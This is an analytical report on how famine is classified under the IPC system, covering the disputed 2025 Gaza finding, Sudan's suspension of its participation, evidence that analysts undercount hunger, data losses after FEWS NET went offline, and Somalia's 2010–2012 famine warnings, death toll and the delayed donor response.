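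COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that a second July survey had put the figure at only 12 percent, and that the committee had emphasised the higher one even though its annex rated both as equally reliable. This is a fair criticism of how the committee presented the evidence, but it weakens the conclusion less, because a simple average of the two surveys is 24 percent, still above the threshold. After weighing all the evidence, the analysts estimated 30 percent. The committee had also seen a problem with the questions, and recommended that agencies check whether their Arabic versions of the hunger questionnaire matched and find out why different measures of hunger gave different results.

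No one had been able to conduct a random survey of children, so the committee assessed malnutrition using arm measurements from clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programmes. It found that the malnutrition rate in Gaza governorate had passed 15 percent, the famine threshold for arm measurements, and was doubling about every four weeks.

Israel disputed the threshold, the sample and the trend. The IPC Famine Review Committee had used a ratio of 1.9 to convert between the two measures of malnutrition, but COGAT and the ministry calculated 1.3 from the same research. At that ratio, 15 percent by arm circumference corresponds to 19.5 percent by weight and height, far below the standard threshold of 30 percent, and the equivalent arm-circumference threshold would be about 23 percent. In its December reply, the committee explained that it had divided one median by another and that other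 methods could give somewhat different ratios. That makes the conversion look less certain than a single figure of 1.9 suggests. The committee's better defence is that it had also considered disease, water, health care and food supply.

The sample could have been biased in either direction. Parents of thin children may be more likely to bring them to a clinic, which would make the rate too high. But many screenings left out children already in treatment, and many of the children screened were receiving extra food. The committee judged that, on balance, the figures were too low. That is plausible, but only a random survey could have confirmed it. Aid agencies had planned one during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

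The argument over the trend was the most serious. COGAT and the ministry pointed out that the full set of July screenings, covering more than 15,700 children, averaged 12.2 percent, below the threshold. The data in the annex to the committee's report also showed almost no change between the first and second halves of the month. According to Israel, the IPC acknowledged on 30 August that the annex did not contain the data behind the analysis, which had come from a larger set received on 12 August. Israel then accused the IPC of including poor-quality samples in that set and changing the dates of the largest sample.

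A July average of 12.2 percent does not by itself rule out Famine. If the rate was doubling every four weeks and screening was spread evenly, a four-week average of 12.2 percent implies a rate of about 17 percent by the end. If the rate was flat, it never reached 15 percent. The dates of the samples therefore matter a great deal. In December the committee explained that aid agencies update the database almost daily, so copies taken on different dates differ slightly, and that none of the differences had changed a result. It did not address the accusation about the sample dates. The committee would have avoided much of this dispute by publishing the right data on 22 August.

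The committee had no direct evidence that the death rate had reached the threshold. Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation by 15 August, and the most recent average was six a day. COGAT and the ministry calculated that a famine in Gaza City alone would have been killing 100 to 200 people a day.

The threshold covers all deaths from causes other than injury, while the health ministry's figure covers only deaths that doctors attributed to malnutrition itself. Hospital records would also miss the many people who were dying at home. An earlier household survey had found about twice as many deaths as the ministry had recorded, though violent deaths probably accounted for much of that difference. Even so, undercounting would have to be very large to explain why the ministry's figure is so far below the threshold. The committee inferred that deaths had passed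 the threshold from how fast malnutrition was rising and from the collapse of health care, as its rules for "reasonable evidence" allow. This inference rests mainly on the malnutrition trend, so readers who doubt that trend have little other evidence to consider.

Food prices fell sharply in late July and early August, and more aid began to arrive. Israel accused the committee of ignoring these changes, but the committee had noted that August deliveries might reach the 62,000 tonnes needed. It argued that people who had gone hungry for months would need more than the minimum to recover. Better supplies were a good reason to doubt the projection that Famine would spread to two more governorates by the end of September, but a weaker reason to doubt the finding for July and early August, because people take weeks or months to recover from wasting.

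Israel also accused committee members of political bias. The report urged governments to "exert maximum pressure to achieve a ceasefire". A ceasefire may well have been the surest way to end the hunger, but recommending one made it easier for critics to portray a technical review as advocacy.

The evidence was strong on hunger and suggestive on malnutrition, but the death rate was inferred. A strict reader could say that only one criterion had clear evidence, when the rules require two. De Zwarte and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the committee delayed its finding because it lacked good data on deaths, even though about 95 percent of Gaza's people had been in Phase 3 or worse since December 2023. Both criticisms are about how much direct evidence to require where nobody can safely gather it.

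### Sudan since 2024

War broke out between Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, in April 2023. In July 2024 the Famine Review Committee concluded that Famine was under way in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people south of El Fasher, where fighting had severely restricted aid. The committee suspected that other camps nearby were in a similar state, but did not classify them without better evidence. Five months later, in December, it found Famine in two of them, Abu Shouk and Al Salam.

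Sudan's government rejected the Zamzam finding. In late December 2024, just before the committee's next report, it suspended its participation in the IPC. Reuters reported that the agriculture minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty.

The committee published its December report despite the suspension, and in November 2025 it added El Fasher and Kadugli to its findings. A government's place in the working group evidently does not give it a veto. But the analysts lost the government's cooperation just as other sources were disappearing. Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen* described how FEWS NET's data had gone offline and fighting had forced the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières to stop working in Zamzam.

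With so many losses at once, the harm done by the suspension alone is hard to determine. Some data collection continued or resumed, and the IPC drew on nutrition surveys carried out since January 2026 for its October alert. The surveys showed Critical malnutrition, the level below the famine threshold, across much of Darfur.

Israel responded to an unwelcome finding by disputing ratios, samples and dates. Outsiders could check these objections, and some exposed real weaknesses. When Sudan faced an unwelcome finding, it withdrew, which pointed to no errors that analysts could correct and left them with less information.

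### Whether analysts are too cautious

In 2021 the IPC asked Lentz and colleagues to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois, and their results suggested that analysts understate hunger. Donors often suspect that analysts exaggerate it to attract money. The researchers heard this from many of the more than 20 aid officials and analysts they interviewed, and one donor told them that working groups had an incentive to inflate the numbers.

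Researchers examined nearly 10,000 assessments of individual areas, covering 917 million people in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They looked closely at the threshold between Phase 2 and Phase 3, where an area is officially classified as a crisis in need of urgent action. An area reaches this threshold when 20 percent of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. Famine has a separate 20 percent threshold.

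The researchers sorted the areas into groups five percentage points apart, by the share of people in Phase 3 or worse. They then fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many areas would fall into each group if the threshold had no influence on the analysts. If analysts were inflating their figures to win funding, there should have been a surplus of areas at or just above 20 percent. The surplus was just below:

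| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Number of areas compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 15 percent | 46 percent more |
| 20 percent | 3 percent fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25 percent | 15 percent fewer |
| 30 percent | 19 percent fewer |

The surplus at 15 percent is about as large as the combined shortfall in the three bins above it, which suggests that working groups moved doubtful areas below the threshold. But the shortfall is largest at 30 percent, where areas are not borderline. Either some working groups cut their estimates sharply, or the smooth curve is inaccurate in that part of the range.

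For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the survey results that the working groups had used. They averaged the different measures of hunger for each area and compared the average with the group's decision. The averages implied 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. On this estimate, the IPC missed 66.2 million people, more than one in five of those in Phase 3 or worse. Only about 6.5 percent of them were in areas near the threshold, so most of the gap must have other causes.

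Lentz and colleagues compared working groups' estimates with an average of several imperfect measures, which is not the true number of hungry people. Working groups are supposed to correct survey results with local knowledge, as analysts did in Tete, Mozambique, but this method counts every such correction as an error. The gap remained when the researchers left out each measure in turn, so one misleading measure is unlikely to explain it, though analysts may have had good reasons to discount several at once. In Afghanistan, the researchers could not rule out that groups had lowered their figures because they expected food aid to arrive.

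The gap was larger where the measures of hunger disagreed more. Kathy Baylis, another co-author, told UC Santa Barbara that the groups worry about accusations of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount." The pattern fits her explanation, though the researchers could not observe the meetings.

The findings weaken the common suspicion that the IPC routinely exaggerates. They don't show that analysts are too slow to find Famine, because the study found no undercounting of people in Phase 4 or worse and its sample included only one case of Famine. The findings also matter for early action, because an area wrongly left in Phase 2 may miss the help that would have kept it from getting worse.

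### The loss of data since 2025

FEWS NET went offline on 30 January 2025, after the new US administration froze foreign aid. The network had been tracking food insecurity in nearly 30 countries (Njeru, *Kenya relies on USAid famine warning system*). The US Geological Survey posted some of the information on a temporary site, but one of the agency's scientists told the news outlet Context that it was "in no way a replacement". The interruption lasted through June and affected two of the network's three regular assessment rounds that year, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026).

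The wider cuts also affected the IPC because many of the aid organisations that supply its data depended on USAID's money, though the IPC itself did not. One of them, Action Against Hunger, told Devex that it expected to do fewer field surveys.

The World Bank has quantified the decline in data collection. WFP interviewed 1.1 million households in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. By early 2026, the UN's refugee and migration agencies had cut their data staff by around 40 percent. In some places, agencies disbanded networks of interviewers and local informants that had taken years to build, and new funding will not restore these networks quickly. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could supply newly collected data for their regular food security analysis.

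Hunger can appear to fall when fewer countries have usable data. The Global Report on Food Crises set out to cover 65 countries and territories for 2025, but 18 had no usable figures on acute food insecurity. The World Bank estimates that about 44 million of the 335 million people in Phase 3 or worse lived in countries without usable data. Counting only the countries with data gives 291 million, which could be mistaken for an improvement. Donors who compare annual totals therefore need to check that the totals cover the same countries.

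*When crises disappear from view*, published by the International Food Policy Research Institute in October 2026, identifies Somalia and Nigeria as countries where reduced coverage has left vulnerable people less visible. Jean-Martin Bauer of WFP and Steven Were Omamo, who wrote it, accept that AI, modelling and satellite images can fill some gaps, but argue that decisions about aid still depend on regular data from households. Satellites can show that a harvest has failed, but not whether a family has gone a whole day without eating or how many of its children have died.

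FEWS NET has since resumed its work, but *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (Bouscaren, 2026) reports that it stopped posting data again in the summer of 2026, this time on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, then announced that it would restart in September. The pause left aid workers in Somalia without one of their main sources of warning in a year when the country was again at risk of Famine.

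## Somalia, 2010 to 2012: the warnings, the declaration and the deaths

The rains of April to June 2010 were good across most of rural Somalia, and the number of people short of food fell. The October to December rains then failed during La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific Ocean that tends to bring dry weather to East Africa, and the rains of April to June 2011 were poor. According to FEWS NET's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity* (2013), the year to June 2011 was the driest in the eastern Horn of Africa in 60 years, and Somalia's cereal harvest was the smallest since the civil war of the early 1990s. Livestock died and farms hired fewer labourers, so poor families had less money just as food became scarce. In Bay, a farming region in the south, the price of red sorghum rose 240 percent between June 2010 and June 2011.

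### Eleven months of warnings

FEWS NET and FSNAU began warning of the drought before it started. Nur, Busili and colleagues, in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, set out the main warnings in order. They were members of FSNAU's nutrition team, and their list runs as follows:

| Date | Issued by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET, FSNAU | La Niña could damage the next harvest and dry out pasture |
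| 28 September | FEWS NET | La Niña will probably last into early 2011 |
| 2 November | FEWS NET | Supporting livelihoods now could soften the effects |
| 26 November | FSNAU | Poor rains are already having an effect |
| 16 December | FSNAU | Severe crisis will continue in most of the south |
| 26 January 2011 | FSNAU | Crops have failed, and people and livestock are very short of water |
| 15 March | FEWS NET and partners | The crisis will probably worsen, because forecasters expect poor rains |
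| 21 March | FEWS NET, FSNAU | Extreme food insecurity is likely |
| April | FSNAU | The country could slide into a deeper crisis |
| 6 May | FEWS NET | The April rains were poor |
| 7 June | FEWS NET and partners | Herders and farmers on marginal land face moderate to extreme food insecurity |
| 20 June | FSNAU | Food prices have reached a record after two poor seasons |

Published counts of the warnings vary widely. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) gives 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors between August 2010 and the declaration. FEWS NET gives 16 "increasingly dire warnings". The two figures are compatible, because FEWS NET left out its regular reporting and Bailey's total appears to include it, so the other 60 or so bulletins were presumably routine. The list above describes about 15 documents, which fits the lower count. Donors therefore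 received a bulletin every four or five days, and about one in five was a special warning.

For most of the eleven months, the warnings concerned drought, prices and hunger, not famine. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* dates its specific famine warning to March 2011, four months before the declaration. Accounts differ on how strong that warning was. FEWS NET later described it as a warning that famine was likely if the April to June rains failed, while Bailey's timeline describes famine as only "possible" in that case. ENN, which publishes Field Exchange, quotes the alert of 15 March as predicting "localised famine conditions" if the worst-case assumptions came true. A donor who read those words could reasonably have seen famine as a bad outcome that was possible but not expected.

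The case for sending aid did not depend on that distinction. In the same alert, which Refugees International's *We Were Warned* quotes, FEWS NET and its partners wrote that food security would stay critical until at least May or June even if the rains were average, and they called for large-scale emergency assistance. On 6 May, almost eleven weeks before the declaration, FEWS NET reported that the April rains had been poor, and the worst case was becoming the likely one.

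By then there were also signs of actual harm. Refugees International cites OCHA figures showing that the median rate of global acute malnutrition (GAM) in the south rose from 16 percent in August 2010 to 25 percent in January 2011 and 36 percent in August 2011. In January the rate was below the famine threshold of 30 percent, but it had risen by more than half in five months. Nur and colleagues report that feeding centres in Kenya's refugee camps recorded more deaths among Somali children in the first quarter of 2011 than in all of 2010. From June, at least 1,300 Somalis a day arrived at Dadaab, the main group of camps in Kenya.

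### The surveys of July and August 2011

FSNAU surveyed Somalia twice a year, around the end of each rainy season, and its regular mid-year round confirmed the famine. In July 2011 its teams carried out 18 surveys in the south, and in August they repeated 16 of them. Staff in Nairobi supervised most of the fieldwork remotely because they could not travel safely. Specialists from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) checked the data.

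The analysts judged hunger by working out how much food poor households could still obtain. In the part of Bakool region where people both farm and keep animals, 40 percent of households were poor. In a normal year, these households met a quarter of their minimum food needs from their own crops, a quarter from wages, a quarter from selling animals and the rest in other ways. By August 2011, crop production had fallen by 88 percent, a day's wage bought 57 percent less sorghum, and a goat bought 76 percent less. Crops, wages and animal sales now met only about 3, 11 and 6 percent of minimum needs. Even if the other sources had held up, these households could obtain only 45 percent of the food they needed to survive. Nur and colleagues give a range of 40 to 50 percent, and the same range for poor households in Bay and Lower Shabelle. Poor households made up 35 percent of all households in Bay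 and 38 percent in Lower Shabelle, well above the 20 percent that the hunger criterion requires.

Malnutrition was also far above its threshold in most places. FEWS NET (2012) reported GAM above 30 percent in 11 of 16 survey locations. Nur and colleagues reported more places above that level, with only two southern livelihood zones at or below it. GAM was 58.3 percent among Bay's agro-pastoralists (people who both farm and herd), 46 percent in the camps for displaced people at Afgoye, outside Mogadishu, and 45.6 percent in the camps in Mogadishu. In each of these places, more than a fifth of young children were severely malnourished.

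Death rates varied much more from place to place. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, rechecked many of the surveys and published the results. A selection follows, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Population | CDR, July survey | CDR, August survey | Date of declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Shabelle, riverside farmers | 6.08 (4.64–7.99) | None listed | 20 July |
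| Lower Shabelle, agro-pastoralists | 4.29 (3.16–5.82) | None listed | 20 July |
| Mogadishu, displaced people | 4.37 (3.42–5.59) | 5.83 (4.73–7.20) | 3 August |
| Afgoye, displaced people | 4.33 (3.38–5.54) | 4.10 (3.22–5.21) | 3 August |
| Middle Shabelle, agro-pastoralists | 2.31 (1.81–2.94) | None listed | 3 August (two districts) |
| Bay, agro-pastoralists | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 2.17 (1.64–2.88) | 5 September |
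| Gedo, riverside farmers | 1.68 (1.04–2.70) | None listed | Never |
| Juba, agro-pastoralists | 1.14 (0.86–1.51) | 1.84 (1.36–2.49) | Never |

The death rate in Lower Shabelle was far above the threshold of 2. Because a survey gives the average over the preceding 90 days, the July result also indicates how long the rate had been above 2. If the rate among the riverside farmers rose steadily from a normal 0.7, it would have had to reach about 11.5 by the end of the period to average 6.08. It would then have passed 2 within the first two weeks, probably before the end of April. The date would be much later only if deaths had surged suddenly just before the survey.

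In Bay, the conditions measured by the three criteria worsened at different speeds. By July, more than half of young children were acutely malnourished, but the CDR was 1.10, and even the top of its confidence interval was well below the threshold of 2. The August survey found a CDR of 2.17, but the bottom of its interval (1.64 to 2.88) is below 2, so this result on its own does not prove that the death rate had reached the threshold. The under-five death rate is better evidence because its whole interval (4.42 to 8.57) is above the threshold of 4 for children.

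The two Bay surveys also suggest how fast conditions were worsening. Each covered 90 days, and they were about a month apart, so they overlapped by roughly 60 days. For the average to rise from 1.10 to 2.17, the death rate in the newest 30 days must have been about 3.2 higher than in the 30 days that dropped out ((2.17 − 1.10) × 3 = 3.2). The surveys are too imprecise for the exact number to mean much, but the death rate in Bay was probably already well above the threshold when the August survey found a 90-day average barely over it.

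Nur and colleagues date a Bay CDR of 2.15 to July, which would mean the region had qualified a month earlier. But their table probably shows the August results, because its Bay figure nearly matches Checchi and Robinson's for August. Its figures for the Mogadishu and Afgoye camps also nearly match theirs if those two were swapped by mistake.

### Declaring famine area by area

On 20 July 2011 the UN declared famine in all of Lower Shabelle and in the agro-pastoral zones of Bakool. On 3 August it added the camps in Mogadishu and Afgoye and the agro-pastoral areas of Balcad and Cadale districts in Middle Shabelle. It added Bay on 5 September. FSNAU and FEWS NET estimated that about 750,000 people were then experiencing famine-level conditions.

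The evidence for famine was much stronger in Lower Shabelle than in Bakool, the other area in the original declaration. Lower Shabelle had death rates two to three times the threshold. Nur and colleagues cite a CDR of 2.11 for Bakool, but it comes from the August survey, after the declaration. In October the CDC identified limitations in the Bakool data, and Checchi and Robinson list no Bakool survey among their results for the second half of 2011. The FSNAU team replied that the evidence on food access and the results from neighbouring areas were enough for an early warning. That is reasonable for a warning, but a finding that famine is already happening needs stronger evidence. Today the IPC would have to decide whether to classify such a case as "Famine with reasonable evidence".

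The UN's famine declarations left out some populations that had very high death rates and a good claim to be included. Under the IPC's present rule for borderline CDRs, riverside farmers in Gedo would have met the death criterion in July because their under-five rate was 5.16, and Juba's agro-pastoralists would have met it in August because theirs was 4.62. In October the settled residents of Mogadishu had a CDR of 2.84, with an interval entirely above 2, but the declaration for the city covered only its displaced people. These death rates alone don't prove that the populations met all three famine criteria.

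Checchi and Robinson estimate that excess deaths stayed above 20,000 a month after the declaration, at least through September. Treatment for severely malnourished children had expanded only modestly by then. According to Nur and colleagues, clinics were treating 9,000 a month in August, up from 7,500 early in the year, while about 160,000 children in the south needed treatment.

Deaths then fell rapidly. FEWS NET attributes this to a substantial increase in aid in September and October, lower cereal prices and excellent rains from October to December. Checchi and Robinson add that measles and cholera epidemics had mostly subsided by late 2011. These changes came too close together for anyone to work out how much each contributed.

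On 3 February 2012 the UN declared the famine over, although nearly a third of the population was still in crisis. There was less evidence for this declaration than for the original one. Armed groups' restrictions had prevented surveys in much of the south after October, so analysts relied heavily on harvest and market data. In the Mogadishu camps, which could still be surveyed in December, the CDR was 2.08, slightly above the famine threshold, but that figure covered the preceding 90 days and conditions may have improved by February.

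### Estimating the death toll

The UN did not publish a running estimate of deaths during the famine. The British government estimated that 50,000 to 100,000 people had died, according to *The Independent*. FSNAU and FEWS NET then commissioned a fuller study from Francesco Checchi, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), and Courtland Robinson, a demographer at Johns Hopkins University. Both organisations had an interest in a result that showed their warnings were right, but the researchers published their code and most of their data so others could check the work.

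Checchi and Robinson split southern and central Somalia into 42 groups by region and way of life, such as herders in Gedo or displaced people in Mogadishu. For each group and month they estimated:

Excess deaths = (CDR − baseline CDR) / 10,000 × population × days

The baseline is the normal death rate. Where a survey covered a population group in a given month, the study used that survey's crude death rate. It had 205 usable surveys from 2007 onwards, but only 61 covered the crisis, and these left most combinations of group and month without data.

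To fill the gaps, they fitted a statistical model to all 205 surveys. It predicts a population's death rate from its location and way of life, nearby fighting, epidemics, the presence of WFP (a stand-in for aid in general) and the amount of cereal a day's wage could buy. About 60 percent of the final toll comes from the model and 40 percent directly from surveys. When they tested the model on surveys withheld from the fitting, its predicted CDR was within 0.5 of the survey result 77 percent of the time.

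The model's coefficients imply that aid mattered most when food was least affordable. One example is agro-pastoralists in the south who live amid frequent fighting but have no epidemic, and whose daily wage buys less than 10,000 kilocalories of cereal, too little for a family of five. The model predicts a CDR of about 1.5 for them if WFP is present and about 2.4, above the famine threshold, if it is absent. This is a correlation, and WFP tended to be absent from places that were dangerous in other ways. But events in 2008 also suggest that aid mattered. Food prices soared that year too, but aid agencies were working in nearly all of the country, and surveys from that time show no rise in deaths.

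The choice of baseline made a large difference to the result. Checchi and Robinson tried three:

| Baseline | Excess deaths | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death rates in 35 surveys from periods when wages bought as much food as at the start of the records | 163,600 | 143,100–185,600 |
| Death rates in 12 surveys from areas then in Phase 1 or 2 | 195,500 | 178,100–213,600 |
| The model's prediction if food had stayed as affordable as before the crisis and no epidemics had occurred | 257,900 | 243,600–272,700 |

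The researchers preferred the model's prediction, which gives the well-known figure of 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. Its advantage is that each group has its own baseline, while the other two methods use death rates from a small number of surveys in other places and years. But it also assumes that there would have been no epidemics without the crisis, which the researchers concede is, strictly speaking, wrong. Some people would have died of measles or cholera anyway, so this assumption raises the estimate.

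The published interval of 244,000 to 273,000 makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The highest and lowest baselines differ by 94,000 deaths, about three times the width of that interval. The researchers also accept that their intervals are too narrow, because the model treats each survey result as a single number and ignores the variation among households. The population is uncertain too, because Somalia had not had a census since 1975. The researchers assumed a national population of 9.3 million, while the UN was still using 7.5 million. A smaller population would lower the estimated number of deaths proportionally.

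The study estimates 595,300 deaths from all causes, of which 290,700 would have happened anyway. That leaves 304,600 excess deaths, 47,000 more than its headline figure. The researchers caution that their baseline totals are slightly imprecise, but this difference is large. A safer conclusion is that the crisis very probably killed between 143,000 and 273,000 people, with the higher end more likely if the preferred baseline is right.

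About 133,000 of the 258,000 excess deaths were among children under five, a tenth of all young children in the south and centre. This number is less certain than the overall toll because it comes from a separate model. For Bay, the two models give 20,900 excess deaths among children under five but only 20,700 at all ages, which is impossible. Young children made up 52 percent of the dead in this estimate and 55 and 66 percent with the other baselines, so their share is more than half whichever baseline is used.

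Lower Shabelle and Banadir, the region that contains Mogadishu, account for 60 percent of the toll. Among riverside farmers in Lower Shabelle, the crisis killed about one in four children under five. Many deaths also happened where the UN never declared famine. About 49,500 excess deaths were in Gedo, Hiran, the two Juba regions, Galgadud and Mudug, and another 30,800 were among settled residents of Mogadishu. Together these make up almost a third of the total. Aid agencies that sent help only to declared areas would have missed all of these people.

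The data from the refugee camps in Kenya and Ethiopia were too sparse for a single estimate of excess deaths. Deaths there may have been anywhere from slightly below normal to several thousand above it.

Somalia's famine of 1992 killed a similar number of people, an estimated 220,000, but out of a smaller population and in only a year. During the drought of 2022 to 2024, analysts never classified any area in Famine. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* estimates 71,100 excess deaths nationwide between January 2022 and June 2024 under one of its baselines, with an interval of 28,200 to 125,100. The toll was probably far lower than in 2010 to 2012, even though the population had grown to nearly 19 million.

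### How many had died by 20 July

Excess deaths began to rise in October 2010 under the preferred baseline, and in December under the other two. They exceeded 20,000 a month from May 2011, which implies a minimum of roughly 53,000 excess deaths in the 80 days between 1 May and the declaration.

The true number was probably higher. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* (2013) puts the peak at about 30,000 excess deaths a month between May and August. The death rates support this estimate. At the peak, the crude death rate across the south and centre was about 2.5 per 10,000 people a day, compared with a normal rate of about 0.7. The study's percentages imply a population of 5.6 million, so the difference of 1.8 means about 1,000 excess deaths a day. At that rate, there would have been about 79,000 excess deaths between 1 May and 20 July.

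A common claim is that half of the victims had died before the declaration. Refugees International writes that at least half of the deaths had occurred by then, but elsewhere in the same report it writes that half of the people experiencing famine had died. The second claim is wrong, since the crisis killed under 5 percent of the population.

The claim about half of the deaths can be tested against the total of 258,000. Half of that is 129,000. If 79,000 people died between 1 May and 20 July, another 50,000 must have died between October 2010 and April 2011, an average of about 7,000 a month. The result for different averages is:

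| Average excess deaths a month, October 2010 to April 2011 | Total before 20 July | Share of 258,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 107,000 | 41 percent |
| 7,000 | 128,000 | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 149,000 | 58 percent |

Deaths would average 10,000 a month if they rose steadily from zero at the start of October to 20,000 a month at the end of April. If they rose slowly at first and then accelerated, the average would be lower.

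Deaths in the months after the peak help narrow the range. Four months at 30,000 make 120,000 deaths, and September and October added at least 40,000 more if both months exceeded 20,000, as stated in the study's summary. That leaves at most 98,000 for the seven months before May and the six months after October combined. If the months before May averaged 4,000, as many as 70,000 deaths would remain for November to April, or nearly 12,000 a month. Such a slow decline is hard to reconcile with the rapid fall that Checchi and Robinson describe. In the Mogadishu camps, for example, the CDR dropped from 5.83 in the August survey to 1.79 in October.

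Half is about right as a central estimate of the share of deaths that came before the declaration, but "at least half" is too confident. A fair range is 105,000 to 150,000 deaths before the declaration. The toll is least certain for the early months, because few surveys covered the period before May 2011 and the estimates for it come mainly from the model. The higher baselines, which put the start of the rise in December, would give fewer deaths before the declaration but also a smaller total.

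When the study came out, Philippe Lazzarini, then the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, said it confirmed "that we could have done more before famine was declared" (UN News, *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, 2013).

### Moving the surveys earlier

Excess deaths had been rising for about nine months when the July surveys confirmed the famine. Checchi and Robinson suggest holding the year's first round of surveys between February and April instead of in June and July, and staying flexible enough to run extra surveys whenever conditions seem to be getting worse.

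An earlier round of surveys would have given donors direct evidence of rising deaths, but it might not have led to a finding of Famine. If there were 10,000 excess deaths a month in early 2011, the CDR across the south and centre was only about 1.3. Lower Shabelle was probably worse, and a survey there in April might have found a rate approaching 2. Elsewhere, analysts would most likely have reported an Emergency, with deaths at about twice the normal rate and malnutrition rising.

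Under the IPC scale, an Emergency (Phase 4) already warranted urgent relief. Checchi and Robinson also recommend reviewing how agencies use the classification, because substantial aid arrived in Somalia only after deaths and malnutrition had reached Phase 5 levels. Earlier surveys would have saved lives only if donors and agencies had been willing to act on an Emergency.

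## Finding out why the warnings brought no early response

By early 2011 donors and aid agencies had received repeated warnings of a severe crisis in southern Somalia, but they did not expand relief on a large scale until after the UN declared famine on 20 July. One explanation is that war and counter-terrorism law kept aid out. Other possible explanations are officials' incentives, the content of the warnings, and a general habit of waiting for proof. The cause of the delay matters when choosing a threshold for declaring a crisis, because an earlier declaration might persuade a hesitant donor but could not make an armed group admit aid workers.

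### Access and law

Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, argue that aid agencies can respond to an early warning only if five conditions hold. They found serious problems with all five in southern and central Somalia:

| Condition | Meaning | Situation before the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The agency or a partner works in the area | WFP left in January 2010 |
| Access | The agency can reach people in need, usually because every side in the war accepts it | Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that ran the worst-affected areas, banned WFP |
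| Operational capacity | The agency has enough staff and supplies | Most agencies managed their projects from Nairobi because the area was unsafe |
| Adequate funding | Enough money arrives in time | Funding fell by half between 2008 and 2011 |
| Legal protection | Staff can work without fear of prosecution | Aid workers risked prosecution in the US if al-Shabaab obtained their aid |

Rob Bailey, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, co-wrote this paper and wrote two longer studies of the failure, so the three are not independent accounts.

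The biggest loss was in food aid, because WFP left. Its staff had been attacked repeatedly, and a UN monitoring group was about to allege that large amounts of WFP food had gone to al-Shabaab and others. Pressure from US counter-terrorism rules may also have contributed to the decision. Al-Shabaab banned the agency soon afterwards, so it could not return as the famine approached.

WFP nevertheless remained the "provider of last resort" for food in Somalia, so it had to do its utmost to ensure an adequate response. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, found that WFP had not discussed its withdrawal with the group of agency heads who directed relief in Somalia. The committee that coordinated food aid, which WFP led, appears not to have met in the last five months of 2010. It met twice in early 2011 and not again until just before the declaration.

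US law affected even the agencies that al-Shabaab tolerated. Presidential orders made financial dealings with the group a crime, and a separate law against material support for terrorists carried up to 15 years in prison. According to Bailey, agencies feared their staff could be prosecuted. When donors did provide money, they required checks that raised costs and slowed delivery.

These obstacles only partly explain the delay. Al-Shabaab's largest ban, on 16 UN agencies and international aid organisations, came in November 2011, four months after the declaration, so it could not have delayed the response to the warnings. According to Seal and Bailey, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Somali Red Crescent, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several Islamic charities kept permission to work in al-Shabaab's territory before and during the famine, with some restrictions. The IASC,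 a committee through which the major aid agencies coordinate, lists the ICRC among the organisations that al-Shabaab banned, which conflicts with Seal and Bailey's account unless the ban came late in the famine.

Relief also grew after July, while al-Shabaab still governed much of the famine area. According to the IASC, US and European donors loosened their restrictions once the UN had declared famine. Aid workers could not remove the threat of prosecution they faced in June, but the governments that had written the rules could change them.

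Funding was also up to donors, so listing it as a missing condition partly restates the problem. A shortage of money explains why an agency did little, but it leaves open why donors gave so little. Seal and Bailey argue that Western governments put weakening al-Shabaab ahead of preventing famine. Bailey also considers whether the US withheld aid on purpose to weaken the group, but calls this unproven.

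### Why delay suited officials

For his 2012 study, Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and early-warning services. He does not say how many held each view, so the interviews are better evidence of how delay happened than of how common each cause was.

One explanation is that donor officials risk more blame for acting early than for waiting. If an official releases money for a crisis that does not arrive, anyone can trace the "waste" to that decision, and it may damage the official's career. If the official waits and people die, many donors share the blame, and none of them could have prevented the crisis alone. Successful early aid also brings little credit, because a prevented crisis looks much like an exaggerated one. Bailey's 2013 study describes delay as a way for officials to manage risks to themselves. They can ask for more information or pass the decision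 to someone else, but the risk to hungry people remains.

Estimates of the cost of drought relief show how far an official's interests can differ from the public's. Bailey cites a study for the British government that put a single emergency response in Wajir, a district in northern Kenya, at $257 million and early action at $85 million. If early action removes the need for the emergency response, it is cheaper on average whenever:

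probability of a crisis > cost of early action / cost of emergency response

For Wajir, the ratio is 85 / 257, or 33 percent. For southern Ethiopia, where the estimates were $209 million and $1,614 million, it is 13 percent. A donor that cared only about money should therefore have been willing to act on warnings that were wrong almost two times in three in Wajir and six times in seven in southern Ethiopia. Counting the lives saved makes the case for acting early stronger. But an official who approved early responses to six false alarms might lose the job before a warning proved correct.

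Aid agencies had similar problems. Staff in the affected countries followed the warnings, but headquarters usually decided whether to launch an emergency response. Some staff forwarded a warning by email to managers who might receive more than 100 messages a day, and felt they had done their part. One interviewee said agencies kept so few records that nobody could tell whether anyone had made a decision. In another agency, country staff were slow to raise the alarm because they feared overspending their budget and did not know that the agency already had funding arrangements for this situation.

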